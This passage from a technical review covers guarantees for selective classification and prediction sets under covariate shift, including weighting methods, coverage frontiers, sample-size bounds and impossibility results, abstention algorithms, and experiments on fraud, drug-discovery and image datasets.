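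Qiu and colleagues also distinguish two asymptotic guarantees. Under theirs, the probability that the risk stays below α approaches 1−δ. The guarantee in other work is that, with probability 1−δ, the risk stays below α plus an amount that shrinks to zero. The risk may then exceed α slightly in most calibrations, so Qiu and colleagues' guarantee is better for an operator with a hard limit.

With estimated weights, the guarantees of Bai and Jin hold only in the limit. The basic version also requires the weights to be consistent, meaning that they converge to the true ratio as the unlabelled samples grow. The doubly robust version can instead rely on a model of the loss. In the running example, a domain classifier that keeps assigning a weight of 1.5 to unfamiliar questions leads to an estimated selective risk of 9.3% at the lenient threshold, and a larger batch or more labels would not change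 this.

### Weights that are constant on preset cells

Liu and colleagues obtain a finite-sample guarantee for selective risk with estimated weights by assuming a particular form of shift. Before seeing any data, the operator divides the inputs into K cells and assumes that the true weight is constant within each, which reduces the unknown ratio to K numbers. At every threshold, the classifier must accept or refuse whole cells, so the cells have to separate inputs by confidence score as well as by kind.

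The procedure has these steps.

1. Split the source data into one part for estimating weights and one for testing risk. Split the unlabelled target data into one part for estimating weights and one for checking coverage.
2. Estimate each cell's weight as its target share divided by its source share, clipped at the ratio bound B.
3. For each threshold, compute a budget ρ that, with high probability, exceeds the mean absolute weight error over the answered cells.
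4. Certify the threshold only if the upper confidence bound on the mean of ŵS(L−α) is at most −ρ, and the lower confidence bound on target coverage reaches the floor β.
5. Among the certified thresholds, return the one with the highest lower bound on coverage. If there are none, refuse.

Step 3 sets a stricter requirement to offset errors in the weights. By the error identity, these errors can lower the tested mean by at most ρ, since |η−α| is at most 1. The coverage check uses no weights, so it needs no such allowance. The operator divides δ among the weight estimates and the tests at all the thresholds.

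The budget covers only answered cells, which helps when the system refuses most of the inputs with uncertain weights. It still has the gap described earlier, because it accounts for the sizes of the weight errors but not for where the classifier errs. With weights of 1.5 and 0.875, the budget would have to be at least 0.42 at the lenient threshold.

Enough unlabelled data can make the budget small. At the strict threshold, the answered questions form two cells, with 64% and 4% of the source. When the weights are estimated from 10,000 inputs from each domain, the mean absolute weight error over these cells is about 0.0095 on average, about half the distance between the true mean of −0.0192 and zero. The budget has to be larger than this average because it must hold with high probability. Most of the error comes from the smaller cell, which contains the answered unfamiliar questions. Its weight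 has a standard error of about 0.17, compared with 0.065 when all unfamiliar questions share one cell.

In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the number of source inputs needed to estimate the weights grows in proportion to B²K, where B is the bound on the density ratio and K is the number of cells. Every cell must also contain enough source inputs, even a cell where the system never answers. With δ_w = 0.025, the smallest cell must have an expected 59 source inputs if there are 10 cells, and 77 if there are 100. With 100 cells, the weights alone therefore require an expected total of at least 7,700 source inputs. These inputs need no labels in principle, although the published procedure takes them from the labelled source sample.

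If the weight varies within a cell, the histogram can still estimate the cell's average weight correctly, but the tested mean may be wrong. For answered cells with source shares p_k, the error equals

$$-\sum_{k} p_k\,\mathrm{Cov}_P\big(w(X),\,\eta(X)\mid X\in\text{cell }k\big).$$

The threshold looks safer than it is when, within a cell, the classifier errs more often on inputs that are more typical of the target. For example, a cell might hold 10% of the source. Half of its inputs have weight 1 and an error rate of 5%, and the other half have weight 3 and an error rate of 25%. The covariance between weight and error within the cell is then 0.1, so the tested mean is too low by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That is more than half the strict threshold's distance from zero.

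The budget ρ does not include this error, and more data cannot remove it. Liu and colleagues state that the operator cannot estimate it from inputs alone. In a synthetic test they designed to produce such a covariance, their certificate approved thresholds that broke the limit. They compare the assumption of constant weights to the assumption of covariate shift. An operator who can list the reasons for a shift in advance, such as a known change in the proportions of a few customer groups, has grounds to assume constant weights. The grounds are weaker when the cells come from the output of a domain classifier, because inputs with the same output may still have different true weights.

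## Proved limits on how much coverage can be certified

A system can meet a risk limit α by answering almost nothing, so the full effect of a shift appears only when the operator also requires coverage of at least β. The system must then answer inputs that are harder to certify. Some combinations of α and β are impossible for any method, and others are possible only with more data.

Most of the theory for this joint requirement under covariate shift comes from Liu and colleagues, whose preprint dates from August 2026. It is unclear whether anyone outside the group has checked their proofs. They consider procedures that receive n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target inputs and a preset list of thresholds. Each procedure either certifies that one threshold has target selective risk at most α and target coverage at least β, or certifies none. A procedure is valid if it issues a false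 certificate with probability at most δ for all distributions and error rates that satisfy covariate shift and the ratio bound.

### The coverage frontier

Suppose an operator knew the error rate of every target input. The best rule would answer the safest inputs first and continue until the error rate among the answers reached α. The coverage at that point is the frontier β*, and no rule can answer more inputs within the limit. To compute it, sort the target inputs from safest to riskiest and let η*(u) be the error rate at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The error budget left at coverage c is

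$$\varphi(c)=\alpha c-\int_0^c\eta^*(u)\,du ,$$

and β* is the largest c at which φ(c) is not negative. Inputs with an error rate below α add to the budget, and riskier inputs use it up.

Suppose the error rate is 2% on 50% of target questions, 15% on another 30% and 40% on the remaining 20%. The table shows how much each group changes the budget, in percentage points of all target questions.

| Group | Share of target | Error rate | Change at α = 10% | Change at α = 5% |
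|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | −6.0 | −7.0 |

At α = 10%, the system can answer every easy and medium question and have 2.5 points of budget left. Each point of coverage from the hard group uses 0.3 points of budget, which allows another 8.3 points of coverage and puts the frontier at about 88%. At α = 5%, the easy questions leave 1.5 points of budget and each point of coverage from the medium group uses 0.1, so the frontier is 65%. Halving the risk limit lowers the frontier by 23 points, even for an operator who knows every error rate.

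The 88% figure assumes that the system can answer some hard questions and refuse others. If the confidence score gives all hard questions the same value, any threshold admits all of them or none, and the largest possible coverage is 80%. If the score ranks the hard questions ahead of the medium ones, the budget runs out at 63% coverage.

Covariate shift alone can lower the frontier. In the running example with familiar and unfamiliar questions, the lenient threshold covers 82% of the source within a 10% error limit. The frontier on the target is about 59%, assuming that error rates are constant within each kind of question and confidence band, and that the questions refused at the lenient threshold are the riskiest. A better-placed threshold could meet a 50% coverage floor on the target, which neither the strict nor the lenient threshold met, but a 60% floor is impossible.

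When every threshold that meets the required minimum coverage breaks the risk limit, a valid procedure can certify one with probability at most δ, however much data it uses. The operator then needs a better classifier, a looser risk limit or a lower minimum coverage, as Liu and colleagues concluded for a question-answering system moved from the SQuAD dataset to NewsQA.

### How many examples a coverage floor requires

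If the floor β is below the frontier β*, how hard it is to certify depends on the slack s = β* − β and on κ, the amount by which the error rates of inputs just below the frontier exceed α. At the floor, the remaining error budget is at least κs. In the example with α = 10% and a floor of 80%, s is about 0.083 and κ = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.3, so κs is about 0.025, the 2.5 points computed above.

Near the frontier, the two sample sizes must grow as

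$$n\sim\frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2},\qquad m\sim\frac{\beta}{s^2},$$

where n counts labelled source examples, m counts unlabelled target inputs, and the formulas omit constants and logarithms. The labelled examples have to show that the mean of Z = wS(L−α) is below zero, although it may be only κs below. Abstentions contribute 0 to Z, so the variance of its sample mean is roughly proportional to β/n. The unlabelled inputs have to show that coverage exceeds the floor by a fraction of s, and the variance of the coverage estimate is at most about β/m. Setting each standard error equal to the corresponding margin gives the two formulas.

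For the 80% floor, the formulas give about 1,280 labelled and 115 unlabelled examples. The labelled requirement is larger by a factor of 1/κ², or about eleven, because each point of slack in coverage provides only 0.3 points of error budget. Halving the slack quadruples both numbers. Raising the floor to 84% halves the slack and slightly increases β, so the requirements rise to about 5,400 and 485.

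A threshold with higher coverage makes the coverage test easier to pass but leaves less error budget. The budget falls from 2.5 points at 80% coverage, which is the floor, to zero at about 88%. Halfway between them, at about 84%, coverage is 4.2 points above the floor and 1.25 points of error budget remain. Without shift, and with δ = 0.05 for each test, the normal approximation requires about 1,140 labelled and 210 unlabelled examples to test this one threshold. The omitted constants therefore nearly cancel in this case. Weighting can raise the labelled requirement by up to a factor of about B, and a longer list of thresholds raises it further.

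An operator who knows the weights can also estimate target coverage from the source sample, since E_P[wS] = E_Q[S], and so does not need unlabelled target inputs. This takes on the order of Bβ/s² source examples, or about 350 in the example if B = 3, so the sample collected for the risk test may be large enough for the floor too. If the weights are unknown, unlabelled target inputs are the only direct evidence about coverage.

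Liu and colleagues used simulations to measure how fast the number of labelled examples required grows as the slack shrinks. An exponent of −2 means that halving the slack quadruples the requirement, as described above. They found an exponent of −2.00 in problems built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and −1.62 and −1.85 in two other families of problems. Steep growth therefore appears to hold more widely than the exact exponent of −2.

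### Why a better test cannot avoid these costs

Liu and colleagues prove that, with known weights, data in proportion to the two formulas, with logarithms and factors of B, are sufficient if the list contains a threshold with enough room for both tests. They also prove that no valid procedure can do better than the same rates. This second proof covers risk limits between 20% and 90%, floors up to 60%, and values of κ below half the smaller of α and 1−α. The example's 80% floor is outside this range, so 1,280 and 115 indicate the scale of what suffices with known weights but are not proven minimums.

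The proof that no procedure can do better compares two problems that are nearly impossible to tell apart. Both have a 20% risk limit, a 40% coverage floor and no shift. In problem A, the safest fifth of inputs has an error rate of 14% and the rest have 25%. The frontier is 44%, so s = 0.04 and κ = 0.05. In problem B, the safest fifth has an error rate of 16% and the rest still have 25%. Answering the safest 40% of inputs gives a selective risk of 19.5% in A and 20.5% in B, so every rule that meets the coverage floor breaks the risk limit in B.

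Only labels from the safest fifth can distinguish A from B. With 400 labelled examples, about 80 come from that fifth, and the probability of any outcome differs between A and B by at most 1/4. If δ = 1/8, a valid procedure certifies B with probability at most 1/8, so it certifies A with probability at most 3/8. It therefore fails to certify A most of the time, even though certifying A would be correct. For the requirement on unlabelled examples, Liu and colleagues use two problems with the same source and the same error rates, but the target of one has slightly fewer safe inputs.

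The upper and lower bounds establish how the number of labels needed grows much better than they establish the number itself. They show that 400 labels are too few, while the normal approximation suggests that the standard test needs about 42,500 for a single threshold at δ = 0.05. The formula β/(κs)² gives 100,000. Liu and colleagues describe the bounds as matching up to constants and logarithms, but here that allows a hundredfold gap between the number of labels shown to be too few and the number the test needs.

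### The second moment among answered inputs

Because Z² is at most w²S, the variance of Z is at most E_P[w²S], which Liu and colleagues call the localized second moment. The number of labelled examples needed therefore depends on the weights of the answered inputs, not on the effective sample size over all inputs.

Suppose a rare kind of input makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target. Each rare input has a weight of 100, and every other input has a weight of about 0.9. The mean squared weight is 10.8, so the effective sample size is less than a tenth of n. But if the system refuses the rare inputs and answers all others, the extreme weights have no effect on the risk test. The system then covers 90% of the target, and E_P[w²S] is only 0.81, compared with 0.9 for labelled target examples at the same coverage.

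With a coverage floor of 95%, the system must answer half of the rare inputs. E_P[w²S] then rises to 5.8, a sevenfold increase for five more points of coverage, so the floor partly determines which weights matter. In general, E_P[w²S] equals the average of wS over the target distribution, so it is at most B times the target coverage. The factor B in the requirements comes from this bound.

In the proof, problems A and B must differ in their error rates on answered inputs, because changing the error rate of refused inputs would not affect whether a threshold is safe. The difference is hardest to detect if it is spread over many answered inputs, or if it falls on inputs that are rare in the source and common in the target. The rank correlation between the required number of labels and the normalized localized quantity was 0.936 in one family of simulated problems but only 0.503 in a second.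 The comparison is less clear because 162 of the 640 problems in the second family hit the cap on sample size.

### No reliable certificate from the ratio bound alone

The sample-size formulas assume that the operator knows the weights or can estimate them accurately. Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only that the ratio is at most B, no valid procedure works reliably on every problem in this class, at any sample size. For any such procedure and sample size, there is a problem with a wide margin below the frontier in which the procedure refuses at least half the time.

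They prove the theorem for a 50% risk limit, a 50% floor and any B of at least 2. Their construction depends only on how far each error rate is from the limit, so it also works for a limit of 10%:

1. Make a safe block from 25% of the source inputs, with an error rate of 9% and a weight of 1.
2. Make a risky block from 43.75% of the source inputs, with an error rate of 18% and a weight of 1.
3. Divide the remaining 31.25% into a very large number of tiny cells, and pair neighbouring cells. In each pair, one cell has an error rate of 2% and the other 18%, and a coin toss decides which.
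4. Give one cell in each pair a weight of 1.5 and the other a weight of 0.5. In the favourable version, the 2% cell always has the larger weight. In the unfavourable version, the 18% cell always has it.

A threshold that admits the safe block and all the pairs covers 56% of the target in both versions. Its selective risk is 9.6% on the source. On the target, it is 7.3% in the favourable version and 11.8% in the unfavourable one. The frontier is 75% in the favourable version and 44% in the unfavourable one, so with a floor of 50%, a procedure should certify the first and must not certify the second.

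Source labels provide evidence about which cells have high error rates, and unlabelled target inputs provide evidence about which cells have large weights. To learn whether the high-error cells also have large weights, the operator needs a match, meaning a labelled source example and a target input in the same pair. With K cells, the expected number of such matches is about 0.2nm/K. If n = m = 1,000 and K is ten million, the chance of even one match is below 2%. Without a match, the data have exactly the same distribution in both versions, averaged over the coin tosses. A valid procedure with δ = 5% therefore certifies the favourable version with probability at most 7%.

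A ratio bound does not limit the number of cells, so an operator with more data faces the same difficulty when there are more cells. The difficulty arises because the operator has too many separate weights to learn, and each may be related to the error rate in either direction. Large weights are not the cause, since the shift in this construction is mild, with no weight above 1.5 and an effective sample size of 93% of n.

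### What restores certification

Known weights remove the obstacle, because the operator can see which cell in each pair is more common in the target. A fixed number of cells also removes it. With 100 cells and n = m = 1,000, the expected number of matches is about 2,000, and it grows with more data. The procedure with an error budget for the weights uses preset cells for this reason. It is cautious, and certified only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, compared with 583 for a version given the weights.

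Smoothness can also help, because the construction requires both the weight and the error rate to jump between neighbouring cells. If either one changes slowly enough to estimate accurately from the data, there is no longer a hidden relationship between them. The doubly robust correction of Qiu and colleagues relies on a similar condition.

It is still unclear how much data certification with preset cells requires. Let q_k be the target share of cell k and η_k its error rate. The quantity to test is the sum of q_k(η_k−α) over the answered cells, which does not involve the source shares. The test may therefore not require learning every weight accurately. When the error rates are known, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of target inputs that does not depend on the number of cells. They leave open whether more cells necessarily require more data when the operator must also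 estimate the error rates.

Target labels would settle the question directly. In the favourable version, the normal approximation with δ = 0.05 requires about 460 labelled target examples at the 56% threshold, however many cells there are. Millions of unlabelled inputs, by contrast, provide almost no evidence about the risk.

### Target inputs that the source lacks

All the results so far assume a finite ratio bound, so every kind of target input also occurs in the source. Liu and colleagues separately treat the case where a share q of target inputs is of a kind that never occurs in the source. Source labels give no information about how often the classifier gets these inputs wrong, so a valid certificate has to allow for all of its answers on them being wrong.

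Without a coverage floor, the system can refuse them. With a floor β, it may have to answer some. The other inputs make up 1−q of the target, so the system has to answer at least β−(1−q) from the unseen group. Even if it makes no mistakes elsewhere, the worst-case selective risk is 1−(1−q)/β. This exceeds α when

$$q>1-(1-\alpha)\beta .$$

With a 10% limit on error and an 80% floor on coverage, certification becomes impossible once unseen inputs make up more than 28% of the target distribution. At exactly 28%, the system can reach 80% coverage by answering the other 72% and 8 percentage points from the unseen group. If it makes no errors on the 72%, its worst-case risk is 8/80 = 10%.

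Mistakes on familiar kinds of input lower this cutoff. If unseen inputs make up 25% of the target and the system gets 5% of the rest wrong, the worst-case risk at an 80% floor is (3.75 + 5)/80 = 10.9%, so the operator cannot certify the threshold even though 25% is below the original 28% cutoff. Neither more source labels nor more unlabelled target inputs would help. In practice, the same problem arises when a kind of input is so rare in the source that the labelled sample contains none of it.

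### Learning to abstain from unlabelled test inputs

Another line of work avoids density ratios. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow the target to be any distribution and let the system abstain where the source data do not determine the answer. But they make the strong assumption that a fixed function f gives the correct label for every input in both domains, with no noise, and that f belongs to a known class of classifiers of limited complexity. They measure complexity by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with k input variables, d is k+1.

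Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs:

1. Train a classifier h from the class that labels every source example correctly.
2. Find another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the source examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted target inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, now and in future, and return to step 2.
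4. Otherwise, stop and let h answer the inputs that remain.

The search in step 2 includes f, because f belongs to the class and agrees with h on every source example. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, the search could use f to refuse more inputs, so the algorithm could not stop. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never refuses a source example from the training data, so it also refuses few new source inputs.

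The unlabelled target inputs are essential because a rule chosen without them could not protect against a target distribution concentrated on a single input that h gets wrong. Given these inputs, the algorithm can find a dense cluster whose labels the source data do not determine and refuse to classify it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this approach on handwriting by training on lower-case letters and adding capitals to the test set. A version of the algorithm that chooses its refusals without using any labels refused mostly capitals and remained accurate on the letters it classified.

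Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the marginal risk on the target is at most 2ε* and the refusal rate on the source is at most ε*, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 10%, so the marginal risk is at most 20%. Guaranteeing a marginal risk of at most 2% would take about 14 million labelled examples. This slow improvement is partly unavoidable, because for some classes the sum of target errors and source refusals must provably be at least of order √(d/n), compared with d/n for ordinary learning without shift.

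The guarantee does not set a minimum coverage. The refusal rate on the target is at most the refusal rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two domains. In the running example that distance is 40%, because 40% of the questions change from familiar to unfamiliar. With ε* = 10%, the system could refuse up to half the target. The ratio bound is tighter here because no kind of input is more than three times as common in the target as in the source. Under that bound, the system refuses at most 30% of the target, and its selective risk is at most 20/70, or about 29%. When the two domains have no inputs in common, the total variation distance is 1 and the system may refuse everything.

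Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), improve the rate by charging a fixed cost c for each refusal and 1 for each error ("OOD" means out of distribution). Their algorithm considers every classifier in the class that fits the source labels and treats each as a possible truth. It then chooses the refusals that minimize the worst total loss over all these possibilities. Averaged over the samples, the loss is at most

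$$c\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where TV is the total variation distance. With c = 0.2, d = 10, n = 100,000 and a distance of 40%, the bound is 8.4%.

This bound also limits selective risk. Let e be the expected share of wrong answers and r the expected share of refusals, and suppose that e + cr ≤ l for some l < c. Then e ≤ l − cr ≤ l(1−r), so expected wrong answers make up at most a fraction l of expected answers. In the example, the selective risk in this sense is at most 8.4%, and the refusal rate is at most 8.4%/0.2 = 42%. A lower c tightens the bound on risk but allows slightly more refusals. The guarantee holds only on average, and Kalai and Kanade show that a high-probability version would have to allow extra loss of order c/√n.

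They also prove a version of the bound that replaces the distance with the amount by which the target probability exceeds k times the source probability, and multiplies the second term by k. With a ratio bound of 3 and k = 3, the distance term disappears and the loss is at most 1.1%. The classifier then hardly needs to abstain, because if it is almost always right on the source, it is also almost always right on a target where no input is more than three times as common as in the source.

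The impossibility theorem of Liu and colleagues is consistent with this result, although both assume a ratio bound. In their construction, even the safest cells have some errors, and the error rates follow an arbitrary pattern over millions of cells. Kalai and Kanade rule out both conditions in their classification results by assuming noise-free labels and a class of limited complexity. The noise-free assumption is hard to relax. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best classifier in the class has an error rate η in both domains, then in some problems errors and refusals together must be at least of order √η. When η is 5%, √η is about 22%, ignoring constant factors.

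## Experiments on fraud, image, drug and simulated data

When a reweighted threshold exceeds its error limit on target data, the weights may be wrong, or the classifier may err at different rates on the same input in the two domains. Error rates alone cannot distinguish these causes. Some researchers rule out the second by splitting one dataset into domains with a rule that ignores the labels. Others use domains that already differ, such as photographs and drawings, where covariate shift may not hold. The fraud and simulated experiments below are of the first kind, and most of the image experiments are of the second.

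Only some of these experiments measure selective risk. The fraud study limits false positives and the image studies limit miscoverage, so meeting the limit means missing more fraud in the first case and using larger prediction sets in the second, rather than abstaining more often.

### Bank fraud, with domains built from credit scores

Almeida and colleagues divided the public Bank Account Fraud dataset into domains of low, medium and high credit risk. A record entered the low domain with a probability that followed a bell curve centred on the first quartile of the credit-risk score. Records not chosen could then enter the medium domain, centred on the median, and those still left could enter the high domain, centred on the third quartile. The researchers chose the widths of the curves to maximise the largest weight between any two domains while keeping each domain's expected size between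 50,000 and 150,000 records. They removed the month from the data to exclude drift over time.

Each domain served as the target in turn, with the other two as the source. The researchers trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 70% of the records and kept 30% for calibration and testing, which left between 31,537 and 57,107 labelled source records, depending on the target. The model flagged a record when its fraud score exceeded a threshold. The false positive rate (the share of legitimate records flagged) had to stay below 5% with 95% confidence. Each method tested 1,000 thresholds, starting with the strictest, and kept the most lenient one that passed. The researchers repeated this on 1,000 random subsamples of the source and compared the 95th percentile of the target false positive rate with the 5% limit. If the guarantee holds, the target false positive rate should exceed 5% in at most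 5% of calibrations.

Without weights, the 95th percentile reached about twice the limit when the high-risk domain was the target. In the low and medium domains, the unweighted threshold was stricter than necessary, so the classifier missed fraud that a better threshold would have caught. Ignoring the shift can therefore make a classifier less safe or less useful, and an operator cannot tell which from the source data alone.

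Both weighted methods stayed within the limit except in the medium domain, where the 95th percentile exceeded 5% by about 0.25 percentage points. The division into domains did not use the labels, so a violation of the covariate shift assumption cannot explain this gap. Almeida and colleagues attribute it to errors in the estimated weights. Measurement noise is less likely to explain it, because with 40,883 target records the standard error of a 5% rate is only about 0.1 points.

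Direct weighting with the betting test missed less fraud on average than rejection sampling in all three domains. The large weights built into these domains probably explain the difference, since they hurt rejection sampling more. The limit increased the amount of missed fraud with either method, and the models missed around half of the fraud or more in the low and medium domains.

The repeated calibrations understate how much results would vary between operators. At the largest sample size in the low domain, each run used about 50,000 of the 56,196 source records, so any two runs shared most of their data. This overlap reduces the spread to about a third of what fresh samples would give. The weights were also estimated only once, on the full data, so the runs do not show how much the error rate varies between weight estimates.

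Almeida and colleagues also replaced the betting test with one based on Bernstein's inequality and with another that combines two older bounds. Both gave false positive rates further below the limit and missed more fraud, in some cases nearly all of it. A variance correction that uses the known average weight of 1 also made the results more conservative. Fitting it took half the labelled data, and it widened the range of the loss, which limits the size of the bets.

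Estimating the weights took six to ten minutes per target on a laptop-class processor, and testing all the thresholds took at most about 0.14 seconds. Moving to a new target therefore takes little computation once the operator has unlabelled records from it.

### A synthetic shift in one variable out of 2,048

Park and colleagues simulated a covariate shift with inputs of 2,048 variables. The first variable had a standard deviation of 5 in the source and 1 in the target. The other variables had the same distribution in both domains, and the label depended only on the first variable. The density ratio peaks at 5, so rejection sampling with the true weights keeps about 10,000 of the 50,000 labelled examples. The limit on miscoverage was 1%, with δ = 0.00001.

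With the true weights, rejection sampling met the error limit. Weighted conformal prediction produced smaller sets, but its guarantee holds only on average, and some individual calibrations exceeded the limit. When the weights came from a trained domain classifier, rejection sampling made almost no errors because its sets were too large to be useful. Using weight intervals raised the error rate towards the limit without exceeding it. Wrong weights therefore do not always break a guarantee, and here they mainly made the sets larger. This was probably because the classifier overfitted the 2,047 variables that had not changed and gave a few examples very large weights.

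### Simulated selective classifiers with a coverage floor

Liu and colleagues tested selective risk and a coverage floor together. They simulated 1,024 settings, 256 at each of four strengths of shift, and ran at least 1,000 calibrations in each. A certificate was violated if the target selective risk exceeded the limit or the target coverage fell below the floor, and δ was 5%. The last column below gives the number of settings where a method's violations were statistically significant after Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests.

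| Method | Settings with a certificate | Violations | Settings with clear failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, true weights | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate, estimated weights | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk control without a floor | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Plug-in estimates | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |

The three methods at the bottom do not guarantee both requirements under shift. The method without a floor can fail just by answering too little, so its 108 failures do not necessarily mean its answers were unreliable. The plug-in rule treats estimates as exact and issued certificates in every setting, including many where no certificate was justified. Another baseline, which guards against the worst shift within a range, never issued a certificate.

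The absence of violations is more informative in settings where the certificate passed more often. With no violations in 47 passes, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 6.2%, close to the 5% allowance. The certificate passed at least 47 times in 432 of the 583 settings with true weights and in all eight settings with estimated weights. The simulated shifts had the form that the certificate assumes, with a constant weight inside each preset cell, so the result supports the proof and the code but cannot show that shifts in real data have this form.

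### What estimated weights cost

The drop from 583 settings to 8 reflects both the difficulty of estimating weights and the sample sizes in the simulation. The ratio between the sample sizes needed with estimated and true weights is easier to apply to other problems. In one setting, the certificate with true weights first passed with 4,096 labelled source examples and always passed with 16,384. With estimated weights, it first passed with 524,288 and always passed with 1,048,576, which are 128 and 64 times as many. In this setting, an operator with 20,000 labelled examples could reliably use the certificate with true weights but would never obtain the one with estimated weights.

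Most of the extra data is needed to show that the weights are accurate enough, so the amount needed grows with the number of cells that need a weight. The table shows how often the certificate passed at two sample sizes.

| Number of cells | Pass rate, 1,048,576 source examples | Pass rate, 4,194,304 source examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 72% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 100% |
| 32 | 0% | 100% |
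| 64 | 0% | 0% |

Across these numbers of cells, the extra data needed relative to true weights grew as the number of cells to the power 0.955 (95% interval 0.755 to 1.154), so doubling the cells nearly doubles the extra data. This agrees with the theoretical upper bound, which is proportional to the number of cells. The upper bound also grows with the square of the ratio bound B, but in the simulations the requirement grew only as about B to the power 0.62, so doubling B raised it by about half instead of quadrupling it. For an operator choosing between a finer partition and a looser ratio bound, the finer partition is therefore the larger concern, at least in problems like these.

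The factors of 64 and 128 probably overstate the penalty for not knowing the weights. Liu and colleagues note that the two certificates also divide the failure probability and check the coverage floor differently, so the comparison reflects every difference in how they are constructed.

A further experiment tested whether the risk test caused the loss of power by replacing it with a betting test inspired by the e-values of Bai and Jin and leaving the rest of the certificate unchanged. The new version passed at least as often in every setting and more often in eight, without violations, but the number of settings with at least 47 certificates stayed at eight. A better risk test alone therefore recovers little of the lost power. A different way of estimating the weights might recover more, since nobody has proved that the loss of power must depend on the number of cells.

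The certificate works when the partition is small and the data are plentiful. In a separate run with four cells, it passed every time with 262,144 examples from each domain when the coverage floor was 20 percentage points below the frontier, and with 1,048,576 when the floor was 12 points below. None of the 16,297 certificates in that run was wrong.

### Growth of the labelled sample near the frontier

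In simulations built to match the theory, Liu and colleagues estimated a growth exponent of −2.00 (95% interval −2.142 to −1.862) from nine distances to the frontier. The exponents in two other families of problems were −1.62 and −1.85, so halving the distance multiplies the requirement by about 3.1 and 3.6 instead of 4. Before the main test, they had set −2.3 to −1.7 as the range that would count as agreement, and −1.62 lies outside it.

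The theory's formulas predict this growth better than they predict how many examples a new problem needs. Liu and colleagues fitted the constants at the mildest of the four strengths of shift and applied them to the other three. The predictions ranked the settings well, with correlations of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.89, but their median errors were factors of 1.24, 1.91 and 3.40. An operator who relies on a pilot study of a mild shift could therefore misjudge the number of examples needed under a strong one by more than a factor of three.

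The simulations also compared formulas for combining the effects of labelled and unlabelled data. With 41 combinations of sample sizes, they could not distinguish the theory's formula, which adds the two effects, from the alternatives. With 635 combinations and more repetitions, the closest alternative had 2.2 times the prediction error of the theory's formula. This supports the theory's form of the trade-off between the two kinds of data, though only in simulated problems.

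### Choosing drug candidates

In drug discovery, a model predicts how strongly each untested compound binds to a disease target, and a laboratory can follow up only some of them. Selecting a compound corresponds to answering, and passing over it to abstaining. The labelled compounds often differ from the untested library because laboratories do not pick compounds at random.

Bai and Jin applied their e-value method, SCoRE, to a real drug-discovery dataset, with the money wasted on inactive compounds as the loss. The selective deployment risk is then the expected average waste per selected compound. In the experiment, the average waste among the selected compounds stayed below the limit of 1. This is encouraging because the method's guarantee is only asymptotic when the weights are estimated.

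The value of the selected compounds depends on how the method ranks them. Bai and Jin prove that, without shift and with large samples, the best score is the expected cost minus the limit, divided by the expected reward, with lower scores ranked first. Suppose the limit is 1. Selecting compounds with an expected cost below 1 leaves room for some above 1, and the method should choose those that add the most reward for the room they use. A compound with an expected cost of 1.5 and an expected reward of 1 uses 0.5 units of room per unit of reward. One with an expected cost of 1.2 and an expected reward of 0.2 uses 1 unit of room per unit of reward, so the first compound should rank higher despite its higher expected cost.

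The covariate shift assumption is plausible here if chemists chose the labelled compounds by structure alone, because a compound's binding strength in a given assay does not depend on who chose to test it. The assumption is less plausible when the labels come from different assays, or when chemists relied on knowledge that the model's input does not contain.

### Prediction sets on drawings, photographs and corrupted images

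Park and colleagues tested their method on DomainNet, which has images in 345 classes from six domains: photographs, sketches, paintings, clip art, infographics and quick doodles. The source contained all six domains, and each served in turn as the target. They also tested shifts from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to versions with thirteen kinds of artificial corruption and to adversarial versions, altered slightly to fool a classifier. They set the miscoverage limit at 10%, with δ = 0.00001. Each entry below averages 100 trials and gives the miscoverage and the average number of classes in a set. The "point weights" come from ten bins of the domain classifier's output, and the "weight intervals" allow for sampling error in the same bins.

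| Target | No correction | Point weights | Weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six domains (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 | 9.4%, 10.8 | 7.0%, 17.0 |
| Photographs | 7.9%, 8.7 | 8.7%, 7.1 | 6.8%, 11.8 |
| Doodles | 6.9%, 5.9 | 8.7%, 4.2 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
| Clip art | 10.5%, 10.2 | 8.6%, 14.8 | 6.0%, 25.7 |
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13.1 | 10.5%, 26.1 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9%, 15.4 | 10.3%, 34.5 | 7.6%, 52.8 |
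| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 | 10.7%, 177.4 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 12.7%, 9.3 | 9.5%, 15.9 | 6.1%, 35.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0%, 5.5 | 7.4%, 7.8 | 4.9%, 13.9 |

The weight intervals kept the average miscoverage below 10% in every row. In the first row, where there was nothing to correct, they made the sets about 60% larger than those of the uncorrected method. Infographics were the hardest target. The uncorrected sets missed the true class 36.3% of the time, and the corrected ones contained 216 of the 345 classes on average, too many to tell a user much.

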